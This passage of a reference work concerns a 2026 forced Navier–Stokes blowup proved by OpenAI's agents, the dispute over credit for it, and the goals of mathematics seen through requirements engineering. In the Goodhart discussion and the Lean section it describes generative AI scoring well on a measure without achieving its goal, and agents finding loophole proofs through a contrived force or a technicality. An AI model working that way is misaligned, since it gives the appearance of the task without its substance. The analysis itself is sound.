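f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p

The flow then satisfies the equation automatically, and the hard part is keeping f smooth while u becomes infinite. This would be impossible for a ball, because reaching infinite speed in a finite time takes an infinite force. But in a fluid, the terms on the right can each become infinite and still cancel almost completely.

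The energy also has to stay finite. The vortex's radius and height shrink roughly in proportion to the square root of the time left before the breakdown, and its speed grows by about the same factor. So when the time left falls to a ten-thousandth of what it was, the vortex is about 100 times faster but fills about a millionth of the volume. Energy is proportional to the volume times the square of the speed, so the vortex's energy falls about 100-fold.

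### Whether the result answered the question

Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". Three days after the result, the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem "has apparently been settled" and described its process for evaluating solutions as "deliberately unhurried".

Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago agreed that the Clay problem was settled, but told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that "the most important problem is unsolved". On 17 September three mathematicians had posted a proof that OpenAI's blowup disappears if the force is removed. The method therefore depends on a force unlike anything in nature, and nobody could adapt it to a fluid with no force applied.

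Córdoba defended the force by pointing out that every fluid we know of is under some outside force. But the usual example is gravity, and a uniform downward pull on a fluid of constant density only changes the pressure. A better defence is that a smooth force is always finite, so the infinite speed has to come from the fluid's own motion.

Fefferman's view of a related condition, the prize problem's exclusion of walls, gives the critics some support. Earlier researchers had found blowups next to walls. He told Quanta Magazine that with a wall, the fluid may break down because it interacts with the wall, but without one "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". The same reasoning would favour leaving out a designed force.

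The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Fefferman was talking about S and Silvestre about R. The result meets the official statement but did not show whether a fluid can break down by itself. Experts also cared about another question, which *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026) associates with the mathematician Olga Ladyzhenskaya. She was more interested in whether the equations always determine a single future for the fluid. A flow could break down and still have only one possible continuation, so even an unforced blowup might not have settled her question.

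### The unforced proof in November

On 20 November 2026, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved breakdown for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force, again with heavy use of AI and a Lean version. They had also done the same for the Euler equations with Matei Coiculescu. The Euler paper is written for human readers. The Navier–Stokes paper still needs work, but its strategy is clear.

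That strategy is one that experts had expected might work. It begins with a computer-generated flow that nearly satisfies the equation and nearly repeats itself on ever smaller scales. In the Navier–Stokes equations, a flow that repeats at half the size moves twice as fast and takes a quarter of the time. If the first cycle lasts one second, the whole infinite series lasts

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds

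and the speed doubles with every cycle. Buckmaster and Alpöge then proved that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one. OpenAI's agents could keep whatever was left over in the equation and call it the force, provided it was smooth. Without a force, nothing could be left over.

So K turned out to be true: fluids can break down with or without an external force. But in September, nobody could have deduced the unforced result from the forced one.

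In the terms of this reference, the missing requirement was omitted for experts like Silvestre, who could have stated it in four words ("with no outside force"). It was emergent for anyone who had assumed that the force made no difference, because they noticed it only after OpenAI's proof. The new goal was easy to state once the first answer had arrived, and mathematicians had an answer to it 73 days after OpenAI's announcement. When research is this fast, a slightly wrong goal can result in little lost time. The same mistake would have wasted much more time in 2000, when a mathematician might have spent ten years on C.

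Someone who changes a goal after seeing the answer may also just be unwilling to accept it. In this case, a written record shows that the preference came first. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote that experts expected a blowup with a smooth force and that it should even be possible without one. A researcher delegating a question to an agent can create the same kind of record by noting beforehand which version of the answer they most want.

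### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem is the one people wanted. This is Easterbrook's distinction between verification and validation. As Quanta Magazine points out, people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is equivalent to what mathematicians set out to prove. They can make mistakes both when they turn their question into an English statement and when they translate that statement into Lean.

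Omitting one condition from A can make it false. Suppose someone translates A into Lean but forgets that the starting velocity must fade quickly, and requires only that the velocity and its first derivatives have finite total size, in a certain technical sense. Tao proved in a 2011 paper that some starting velocities that meet this weaker condition have no smooth solution for any length of time, however short, because the pressure can oscillate too much at the first instant. He remarked that this looks close to a negative answer to the prize problem but relies on a technicality. An agent told to prove or disprove the faulty version might well find that technicality. Lean would accept the proof, but it would not help settle whether fluids can reach infinite speed.

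Fefferman's condition on the starting velocity rules this out, which shows the care he took. The missing condition on the pressure in D is a different kind of mistake. A Lean version could have matched his original text perfectly and still differed from what he meant.

The statement is at least much shorter than the proof. OpenAI's paper has more than 160 pages, but its main theorem takes up less than one, so people can concentrate on that page and the definitions behind it. This matters even more for proofs that exist only in Lean. Alpöge produced one such proof, of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with an internal AI model. The proof is enormous, and Tao expects it to take some time to digest.

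Several checks could help, though nobody has tested them on this problem. Two people could translate the statement into Lean separately and then prove that their versions are equivalent. They could check the definitions against known results, for example that flows with a small enough starting velocity stay smooth. They could also use an agent for obstacle analysis, by asking it to spend a day looking for the easiest possible proof and then checking whether that proof exploits something they hadn't intended.

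The first two checks would not have found the gap between C and R, because C is exactly what Fefferman wrote and meant. The third might have found it if the agent had come back with a contrived force and somebody had objected.

### Whether anyone could have closed the gap in 2000

An interviewer in 2000 could have asked Fefferman why he allowed a force in C but not in A. He might have replied that it gave solvers more freedom. The interviewer could then have described an imaginary result: "Someone sends you a correct proof of C. The force is so elaborate that no machine could produce it, and without it there is no breakdown. Are you satisfied?" An imaginary result works like a throwaway prototype and takes little effort to make.

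Judging by his reaction in 2026, Fefferman might have said yes. The interviewer would have had to ask several others who worked on the equations, and some would probably have said no. The institute could then have kept C as it was, required the force to be zero, or offered the prize for either version and said the unforced one was more valuable.

These questions would have been easy to ask, but it isn't realistic to expect anyone to have thought of them. Checking that A and C aren't exact opposites takes a few minutes of logic, and Fefferman very likely knew they weren't, but he couldn't have known that the difference would matter. Until Martínez-Zoroa developed his techniques in a 2021 doctoral dissertation, a proof that relied entirely on a designed force must have seemed very unlikely.

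The Clay Mathematics Institute had a better opportunity to clarify the problem by 2011, when Tao's paper listed the forced and unforced versions as separate conjectures and noted how little connected them. The institute could change the statement, since it did correct the condition on the pressure, and its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) give it sole authority to interpret or modify the prize rules. Dropping the force from C would have been unfair after Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had spent years on a route the statement allowed. But the institute could have added a note, without harming anyone, that mathematicians would especially like to see a breakdown without a force.

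OpenAI could have added a similar line to its instructions: "If you prove C, say whether the breakdown still occurs without the force, and if it doesn't, keep looking for one that does." The agents might have failed at this harder task, but the request would have been reasonable because about 100 of them had just found an unforced breakdown for a frictionless fluid.

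## Whose goals counted: the dispute over credit and the Leiden Declaration

The night before OpenAI announced its result, a quarrel began over who deserved credit for the ideas and how the company had treated two mathematicians working on a related problem. A better instruction might have got OpenAI's agents to look for a breakdown without a force, but it would not have prevented this quarrel. Requirements engineers would call it a conflict between stakeholders, and they have several methods for dealing with one.

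### Two accounts of one weekend

Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent about a year extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method with the help of AI models, including OpenAI's Codex. By Buckmaster's account, they obtained a proof of breakdown for frictionless fluids under a smooth force on 15 August 2026 and had checked it in Lean a week later. They then wanted to spend weeks making it readable. In a statement quoted by Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof "the most horrendous I have ever read".

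Rumours about their work soon spread. Buckmaster says he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September to explain that the work was a personal collaboration and that they would publish shortly. He wanted to talk the following week, but OpenAI pressed for an earlier call, and they spoke on Sunday 6 September. He then learned of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which also used a smooth force. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that he called the word "forced" a "bright red flag" because he knew of almost nobody else working that way.

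Buckmaster says OpenAI made him two offers. In the first, the pair could publish their result and OpenAI would publish its own a day later. In the second, Buckmaster alone could write a paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledging that OpenAI's model had found it. He declined both. He also says that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, twice asked for Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, to be left off the paper, and asked why Buckmaster would ruin his career by going public.

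OpenAI says it contacted the pair after its proof was complete, believing that they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and offered a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

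TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports Bubeck's response on X. He wrote that he never tried to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work, but had thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career, which he says he made after Buckmaster threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press.

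The two accounts agree on most of the events. The main open factual question is whether the drafts the pair put into Codex helped train OpenAI's model. OpenAI says nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It considers it unlikely that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it can't rule this out. Buckmaster has asked for an independent investigation and has written that he is not accusing anyone.

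### Who had a stake, and who had a say

To identify stakeholders, engineers usually start with whoever pays for a system and whoever will use it. They then ask each of them whom else the work affects, including anyone who might lose by it. Asking this about the Navier–Stokes effort soon turns up stakeholders beyond the two sides in the dispute. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), for example, celebrated the result but objected that outsiders can't use the model that produced it.

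| Stakeholder | What they wanted | Source | Say in the task on 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To test its new model on famous problems and inform the world about the pace of AI progress | OpenAI | Full: it chose the problems, the prompts and the computing |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge | Time to write readable papers, and an answer about their drafts | Quanta Magazine and Live Science | None |
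| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | To finish the problem themselves, if possible | Quanta Magazine | None |
| Clay Mathematics Institute | A refereed paper that mathematicians accept after at least two years | Clay Mathematics Institute | Indirect: agents worked from its problem statement |
| Other mathematicians | Access to the tools, and safety in sharing unfinished ideas | European Mathematical Society and Live Science | None |

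Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it "would have been nice to do this ourselves", but that he was very happy for Buckmaster. Fefferman called Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba the heroes of the story.

The dispute over credit could affect who receives the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize. The institute pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and it can include the people who had them in the award. It can also give no prize if it can't settle who deserves the credit. Nobody can win before late 2028, because the two-year waiting period starts only when a qualifying journal publishes the solution. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize, but solvers don't apply for it, since the institute watches the literature and decides for itself.

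Whether Anthropic belongs in the table is less clear. Buckmaster describes the project as purely personal, with no official involvement by either employer. According to TNW, Bubeck wrote on X that the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models, and that he felt he was negotiating with Anthropic by proxy. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company can have no official part in a project and still stand to gain from it. An analyst would have added Anthropic to the list and asked the company what it wanted.

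By its own account, OpenAI had heard only a rumour on 1 September, so it could not have consulted everyone then. But Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public, and Buckmaster's message arrived two days before the agents finished.

### Keeping the accounts separate

Anthony Finkelstein and colleagues developed the viewpoints method in London around 1990. The analyst records each party's requirements separately, in that party's own terms, instead of immediately merging them into one agreed document. Merging too early tends to hide a disagreement behind a phrase that each party reads differently. The analyst uses rules to compare the records and lists any inconsistencies, which the analyst may leave unresolved for months.

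Applying this method and the next two to the dispute is original to this reference. Bubeck claimed in his first message to Alpöge that the model had needed "very little human input". Buckmaster says this turned out to be untrue, because a whole team had chosen the problems and written prompts. Bubeck says the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not have contributed to the mathematics. Comparing the two records shows that Buckmaster was counting all human work, while Bubeck was counting only mathematical ideas. They could have agreed on a sentence that described both.

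The argument over authorship is similar in that, even by Buckmaster's account, the paper he was to write alone would have presented OpenAI's result. He and Bubeck still disagree about whether it was reasonable to exclude Alpöge, but "removed from authorship" sounds much worse if readers think it refers to Buckmaster and Alpöge's own proof.

Separate records can show that the question of whether Codex data influenced the model is still open, and what evidence would answer it, but they can't answer it themselves. According to TNW, the missing evidence is which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and the agents' logs.

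### Who depended on whom

In the 1990s Eric Yu, at the University of Toronto, developed i* (pronounced "i star"), a way of diagramming the people and organisations around a system and what they need from one another. Each link shows which party depends on which, and for what. The thing needed may be a goal to achieve, a task to carry out in a set way, a resource, or a softgoal such as discretion. The analyst then asks what happens to the dependent party if the other fails to provide it.

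Buckmaster and Alpöge depended on OpenAI for Codex and for discretion about their drafts. They could have relied less on that discretion. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, OpenAI doesn't train on what enterprise customers type by default, and people with personal accounts can opt out. Nobody has said publicly which kind of account the pair had.

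The European Mathematical Society points out that OpenAI's proof in turn used a strategy closely related to one that Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested. The three mathematicians had already published it, so they had nothing left to withhold and could rely only on the custom of citing predecessors. OpenAI's paper cites them. Other mathematicians have more leverage because the company needs them to explain the proof and build on it.

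The method also distinguishes an actor from the roles it plays, which helps explain why the talks went so badly. OpenAI supplied the pair's tools but also competed with the pair, while Alpöge was an independent collaborator who also worked for a rival. According to TNW's summary of Bubeck's account on X, Bubeck had wanted to let the pair use OpenAI's internal model to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes, but did not know how to give that technology to somebody from Anthropic. Each side objected to the other's double role, but neither could quickly give up its own.

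### What they could have negotiated

Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the University of Southern California, thought that projects fail when people they depend on end up as losers. In his WinWin method, each stakeholder lists "win conditions", the results that would make them feel they had won. Any condition that nobody disputes becomes an agreement. If two conflict, the stakeholders record an issue, propose options for resolving it, and adopt one as an agreement. They finish when the agreements cover every win condition and no issue is open.

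| Issue | Conflicting win conditions | Option | Could they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The pair want weeks to write; OpenAI wants to announce soon | Both wait a month and publish together | Probably |
| Attribution | The method's inventors deserve credit; OpenAI wants recognition for its model | Credit the method, the Euler result and the Navier–Stokes result separately | Yes |
| Drafts in Codex | The pair want to know if their drafts helped; OpenAI wants to protect its logs | An outside expert reads the logs in confidence | On the procedure, though not on the finding |
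| Priority | Each side wants to be first to solve Navier–Stokes | None | No |

OpenAI's offer to publish on consecutive days did not meet the pair's goal, because it gave them no more time to write. They posted their papers just before midnight on 7 September and OpenAI followed about 12 hours later, much the same schedule as OpenAI had offered, but without an agreement. Buckmaster apologised that one of the papers could "only be described as AI slop".

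A month's wait is risky if somebody else might publish in the meantime. Each side could remove most of that risk by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its Lean proof, a short code computed from the file. The code reveals nothing about the proof, but anyone who later sees the file can confirm that it existed, unchanged, when the fingerprint was published. Neither side would then need to announce quickly to show that it had finished first.

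Credit is easier to assign than the angry dispute made it seem, because the parties deserved it for different things. OpenAI soon recognised the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and claimed priority only for Navier–Stokes.

Bubeck's first message promised Alpöge that "all the academic accolades" would go to the pair, which was generous if he believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes. Once it was clear that they had not, OpenAI could give them publicity, a role in writing the paper or support for the prize, but it could not make them the first to prove the theorem. In November the pair did become the first to prove a breakdown without a force, but this was possible only because the question had two versions, and nobody could have promised them that result in September.

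Boehm's method also works best when every party needs an agreement. By 6 September OpenAI had a complete proof and could publish it without one. Three days earlier, before the agents had finished, the pair would have had a stronger position and OpenAI more reason to bargain. Alpöge was also absent from the calls, having refused repeated requests to attend, according to Bubeck.

### A community writes down its requirements

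Mathematicians had already tried to state what they wanted from work like this. In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists from 10 countries met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, the Netherlands. A working group of 16 then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) and published it on 2 June, three months before the dispute.

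The Leiden Declaration begins by describing values, such as proofs that give understanding as well as certainty, and threats to those values. It then makes 11 recommendations for individual mathematicians, 8 for mathematical organisations and funders, and 4 for policymakers. Individuals should disclose which tools they used, take responsibility for correctness and make an effort to credit the sources of an idea. Organisations should insist on peer-reviewed publication and prepare to get involved "if major mathematical results are claimed using unconventional means". Policymakers should regulate the industry and consult mathematicians instead of relying on press releases.

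Drafting the declaration was a long elicitation exercise. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, told Scientific American that he had never known so much debate over such a short text (*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*). The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, though its secretary general, Christoph Sorger, wrote that he did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence (Gizmodo, *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*). The number of signatories has since grown from about 130 to more than 4,400.

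All 16 members of the group list universities in Europe or the United States, and none lists an AI company, but the workshop included people with industry experience. The group addresses companies in a separate appeal rather than in numbered recommendations because, as it admits, mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions. It asks that collaborations between mathematicians and industry meet the standards expected of any colleague. Compliance is voluntary, even for the mathematicians who signed.

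OpenAI knew about these requirements and had followed some of them. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) describes how, in August 2026, the company released solutions to ten open problems with Lean proofs and, citing the Declaration, declined to claim human authorship. Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, complains that the manuscript also named none of the people who had helped to write it, so readers had nobody to contact. In his view, the manuscript followed the standard's wording but did not serve its purpose.

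The Navier–Stokes release only partly met the same standard. OpenAI disclosed a good deal about how its agents worked and cited the earlier mathematicians, but it announced the result in a blog post before any peer review. This was close to the practice the group had criticised in June, when it objected to companies publicising results on "market timelines".

Other recommendations are too vague to settle a dispute. A reader can check whether a paper discloses its tools, but "put effort into proper attribution" is a softgoal, with no clear test for whether it has been met. In *The Leiden Declaration*, the blogger profbachman expects AI proofs to outnumber human ones and dilute human credit, and sees nothing in the recommendations that would stop this. The recommendations also don't cover the situation that started the dispute. A company that hears a colleague is close to solving a problem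 can put 10,000 agents on it and credit everyone correctly afterwards without violating any of the 23 recommendations.

### Whether the sponsor may simply decide

There is a good argument that none of these people needed a say in OpenAI's choice of problem. The company paid for the computing, and an open problem belongs to nobody. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers its prizes to almost anyone, and a university group that heard the same rumour could have started work without asking. Buckmaster himself wrote that if OpenAI's model had closed the gap to Navier–Stokes, the company should say so loudly, with the history intact.

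The usual reply is that other people bear the consequences, which Collas calls an externality. A computer can now check that a proof is correct, but researchers still have to read it, relate it to other work and teach it, which takes years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's public repository listed 719 mathematical manuscripts by mid-October. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation have committed $15 million to pay mathematicians to evaluate AI research. If all of it went to those manuscripts, that would be about $21,000 each, which is not much for work that could take an expert months.

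Tao is more worried about how researchers will respond. In a post that Live Science quotes, he wrote that if a rumour is enough for a company to put its agents to work on a project, mathematicians have a reason to stop sharing promising ideas, which would reverse "centuries of traditions of open science".

These harms are real, but they don't give anyone a veto over the work, because every mathematician who loses a race to prove a theorem is harmed, and many others gain from having the theorem. The reply does justify a say in the parts of the work that cause the harms, such as how a company releases a proof and what it does with customers' drafts.

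OpenAI has since moved some way towards this. On 21 September, its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that an independent group would guide how the company reviews and communicates results. OpenAI's next large release, on 6 October, drew on that group's advice. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes procedures for correcting papers and citations, and statistics on how many problems the model had attempted, a figure that Collas had criticised the company for leaving out in August. Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called new manuscripts "raw research data" and reported that outside experts, acting as "shepherds", were organising groups to understand the results and advising on their release.

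All these measures apply once a proof exists, but Tao's problem arises earlier, when a company decides what its agents should work on. The company could ask specialists whether anyone is close to a solution, but asking would start a rumour. Instead, a neutral body such as the International Mathematical Union could hold sealed notices of work in progress and tell a company only whether anyone had filed one. Even that might reveal too much, since the belief that somebody had succeeded prompted OpenAI to start.

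## The goals of mathematics, restated five times

Mathematicians can bargain with AI companies more easily if they know what they want from mathematics. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) tried to state this for one part of the subject, problem solving. He wrote five versions and put a question mark after the last. The essay is based on a public lecture in July and is dated 18 August, three weeks before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

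Tao asks readers to suppose that AI will soon solve a reasonable share of research problems at a reasonable cost, and then asks what mathematicians would want. His list of goals for mathematics includes building theories, training students and creating beautiful work, but he focuses on problem solving because he thinks its unspoken goals differ most from the official ones.

### Five versions of one goal

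| Version | Goal | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solve as many unsolved problems as possible | Many of the solutions are wrong |
| 2 | Also verify that the solutions are correct | Nobody understands some of the proofs |
| 3 | Also communicate them so that mathematicians understand them | The writing is so smooth that readers learn little, or nobody takes up the result |
| 4 | Solve problems, verify and explain the solutions, and have the community digest and accept them | The results never get beyond the journals |
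| 5 ("final attempt?") | Also incorporate them into the definitive theory of the field | Left open |

Wrong proofs were a nuisance long before AI. Tao says every mathematician with a public email address is familiar with the steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproven when he wrote. A proof checker such as Lean can reject these, but it can also confirm a correct proof that nobody understands. A website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős already has dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably right, but often no expert has volunteered to vouch for them, and some submitters say they aren't qualified to judge.

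AI-written proofs have nearly flawless grammar, but they often explain trivial steps at length and the new idea too briefly. Better writing would fix that, but Tao thinks a proof can also be too well written. An author who struggled with a step usually leaves traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which readers can use to see where to slow down. Tao calls this "natural friction", and a model that removes the typos may remove it too. He reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in the frustrated notes he wrote when he was young. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought.

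Acceptance by other mathematicians is slow and depends on editors and referees who work for little credit. Tao says authors and their tools can't achieve it alone. In KAOS, a goal that depends on someone other than the software is an assumption, so a user can ask an agent for a verified and readable proof, but not for the field to absorb it. The fourth version also drops "as many as possible", without comment. An agent can maximise the number of problems solved, but the number people digest would soon be limited by how fast they read.

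Tao's procedure resembles obstacle analysis, although the comparison is this reference's own. In obstacle analysis, an engineer supposes that a goal has failed and asks what could have caused the failure, whereas Tao supposes that the goal has been completely achieved and asks why people would still be unhappy. His exercise is useful before delegating to a capable agent because the agent may well achieve the stated goal. For the persona request, the researcher could imagine a classifier that is always right and ask what is still missing.

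Correctness was an omitted requirement, because anyone could have stated it. Human understanding was probably an emergent one for many people, who found out that they wanted it only when they saw a proof without it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, and their proof caused a controversy. Thurston (1993), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, thought the controversy came from people's desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

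The question mark on the last version seems justified, because Tao calls it only "potentially" final and has since given a reason to add to it. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker quotes him as saying that mathematicians pose problems mostly because human attempts to solve them develop the field. Solving a problem too early with AI alone can therefore do more harm than good. None of the five versions mentions who does the solving, so a sixth might ask people to leave some problems alone.

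### Goals that used to advance together

According to Tao, mathematicians could leave these goals unwritten for so long because the goals used to advance together. Someone who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a technique. A community formed around it, students learned it, and it often turned out to be useful elsewhere. The number of solved problems was therefore a fair measure of progress on the other goals, so nobody had to state them.

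This stops working when people optimise hard for the number. Tao cites Goodhart's law, which began as an economist's 1975 observation about monetary policy, in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He expects AI to make the problem worse for two reasons. Generative models optimise for output that looks satisfactory, so they are especially likely to score well on a measure without achieving the goal it stands for. The AI industry also has a financial incentive to produce achievements that are easy to demonstrate and quote.

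An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose ten experts together have 120 working months a year. Without AI, an expert takes eight months to find a proof and two more to explain it, because they came to understand it while finding it. With AI, finding a proof takes a tenth of a month, but nobody learns anything from the search, so an expert then needs four months to understand the proof and explain it.

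| | If experts explain every proof | If experts only find proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 12 found, 12 explained | 15 found, 0 explained |
| With AI | 29 found, 29 explained | 1,200 found, 0 explained |

Experts who neglected explanation could raise their proof count by only a quarter without AI, and they still understood their own proofs. With AI, they can raise it about 41-fold, but nobody understands any of the proofs. A hiring committee that counts proofs would strongly prefer this outcome. Experts who explain everything also more than double their output with AI, from 12 to 29, so AI isn't harmful in itself here.

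Tao expects similar backlogs wherever AI proofs have to wait for people to write them up, review them for journals, or work them into textbooks. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove a result and more for refereeing and explaining. In Zave and Jackson's terms, "people who prove more theorems understand more mathematics" was a domain assumption, which held because of how humans find proofs.

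In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) describes how a student, Sidharth Hariharan, and the mathematician Maryna Viazovska began in 2024 to translate into Lean her proof of the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. The company Math Inc. contributed openly for a while, then finished the job in secret with its own AI agent. Avigad calls the finished formal proof, on its own, "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted the theorem. The participants had wanted to understand the argument better and to build libraries of code for later projects. People who translate a proof by hand tend to do both, whereas AI-generated proofs are often long-winded and of little use for anything else. Any member of the team could have explained these goals in a sentence if the company had asked first. The company has since promised to help improve the code.

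*Navigating the AI Crisis* (Aougab, 2026) leaves open whether the goals were ever as closely tied as Tao suggests, and Thurston's career gives a reason to doubt it. As a young man he quickly proved major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years people were advising students to avoid the subject because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and most researchers left. Thurston thought interesting questions remained, and he blamed his papers for the departures because they assumed background that few readers had. He had also believed that other people wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject and prove some theorems themselves.

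So even without a computer, one fast mathematician could solve problems faster than others could understand the work. Tao says only that the goals typically advanced together. That may still be right, but it depended on people working slowly enough for others to keep up. Thurston's experience also weakens the case for friction. Tao learned a great deal from difficult papers, but he was an exceptional student, and similar difficulty drove others out of foliations.

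### Softgoals and the links between them

Understanding is a softgoal, because no sharp line separates a proof that people understand from one that they don't. In the 1990s Lawrence Chung, John Mylopoulos and colleagues developed the non-functional requirements framework to help engineers reason about such goals. They borrowed the idea of satisficing from Herbert Simon, who used the word for finding a solution that is good enough, even if it isn't the best.

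*The NFR Framework in Action* works through an example in which a credit card company wants its customer accounts to be secure and to perform well. The engineer first divides each of these softgoals into smaller ones. Security becomes integrity, confidentiality and availability, and the accounts are secure enough only if all three are good enough. The engineer then lists techniques, such as asking for a PIN or comparing signatures, and links each one to the softgoals it affects, marking the link with a plus if the technique helps and a minus if it hurts. Storing data uncompressed, for example, gets a plus for response time and a minus for space.

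To evaluate a design, the engineer marks the chosen techniques and works upwards through the links. Roughly, choosing a technique satisfies the softgoals it helps and defeats those it hurts. Checking every request against access rules keeps the accounts confidential and accurate, but it also slows the system down. The engineer has to settle such conflicts by judgment, because there is no formula for them, and records the reason, in this case a belief that an optimised check won't slow responses much.

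Drawing the links can also uncover omitted requirements. For example, one way to confirm a customer's identity is to ask for additional ID. When the engineer looks this up in a catalogue of known side effects, they find that it makes the accounts less user-friendly, and user-friendliness is a goal nobody had listed.

Some softgoals depend on opinion. *Non-functional Requirements as Qualities, with a Spice of Ontology* (Li, Horkoff and colleagues, 2014) suggests turning these into tests by measuring agreement. For example, "The interface shall be appealing" becomes a requirement that 80% of users agree that it is appealing.

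### What it takes for a proof to be understood

The following analysis, which is original to this reference, applies the framework to the softgoal "the proof is understood". This softgoal divides into four smaller ones: readers can follow each step, see why the theorem is true, tell which steps are hard, and use the method on other problems. Each choice an author or agent makes can help or hurt these goals.

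| Choice | Follow each step | See why it is true | Tell which steps are hard | Use the method elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply a Lean proof | Helps | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Begin with an overview of the strategy | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Polish every paragraph equally | Helps | No effect | Hurts | No effect |
| Describe the failed attempts | No effect | Helps | Helps | Helps |
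| Have a computer check thousands of cases | Hurts | Hurts | No effect | Hurts |

The last row reflects a worry that Klainerman (2026) raises in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. If a proof works only because a machine can get through a huge number of cases, it may establish a fact without giving much insight into why it holds. The table also leads to a goal that wasn't on the list, which is to keep the paper short. Most readers would like this, but it conflicts with describing failed attempts, which helps with three of the four softgoals.

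It is much harder to check whether an overview has made readers see why the theorem is true than to check whether the paper begins with one. An engineer could divide this softgoal again, perhaps into "readers can predict what happens when a condition changes". For OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, a tester could ask readers whether the fluid would still break down without the force. But somebody has to choose the questions and decide which answers show understanding, and a reader could have memorised the answers. However far the engineer divides the goal, one person still has to judge whether another has understood.

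A rule that 80% of specialists must say they understand a proof still depends on that judgement, because it only counts their opinions, and mathematicians' opinions about proofs vary a lot. Hanna and Larvor's *As Thurston Says* reviews an experiment in which 112 mathematicians rated a short proof from a book of famously beautiful ones. One group thought it elegant, precise and useful, another thought it useful but not much else, and a third rated it low on everything. Neither their field nor their career stage explained the difference.

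Mathematicians don't always agree on correctness either. In another experiment, 109 mathematicians read an elementary calculus proof, and 27% judged it valid and 73% invalid. Neither verdict would have met an 80% threshold. The participants worked alone and may have read quickly, so discussion might have brought them closer to agreement. But talking to colleagues doesn't always reveal who has understood. Thurston thought that most of the audience at an average mathematics talk gets little from it, and that people may be lost within five minutes and sit quietly through the other 55.

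The framework allows for cases like this by leaving the final decision to a person, which is awkward for an agent working overnight with nobody to ask. The agent can still use the links by writing an overview, recording failed attempts and marking the hard steps, but it won't know whether the result will be good enough.

### An expert-level talk as a substitute test

Nobody can directly test whether a field understands a proof, so Tao suggests testing the authors. They should publish a result only if they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct mathematics and proper credit. He would consider a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even when a computer has verified it.

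The rule is close to a fit criterion because it replaces a vague condition on a whole field with something people can watch. A talk is harder to fake than a well-written paper because experts in the audience can ask questions the speaker hasn't prepared for. The length is also realistic, since Thurston says specialists can often explain the solution to a significant problem in a few minutes of conversation or an hour's talk, although the written version may take 15 or 20 pages.

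The rule would exclude the proofs on the Erdős site whose submitters can't judge them. It would also delay Alpöge's enormous Lean proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis until someone understood it. It might have delayed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper too, since Bubeck said his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics.

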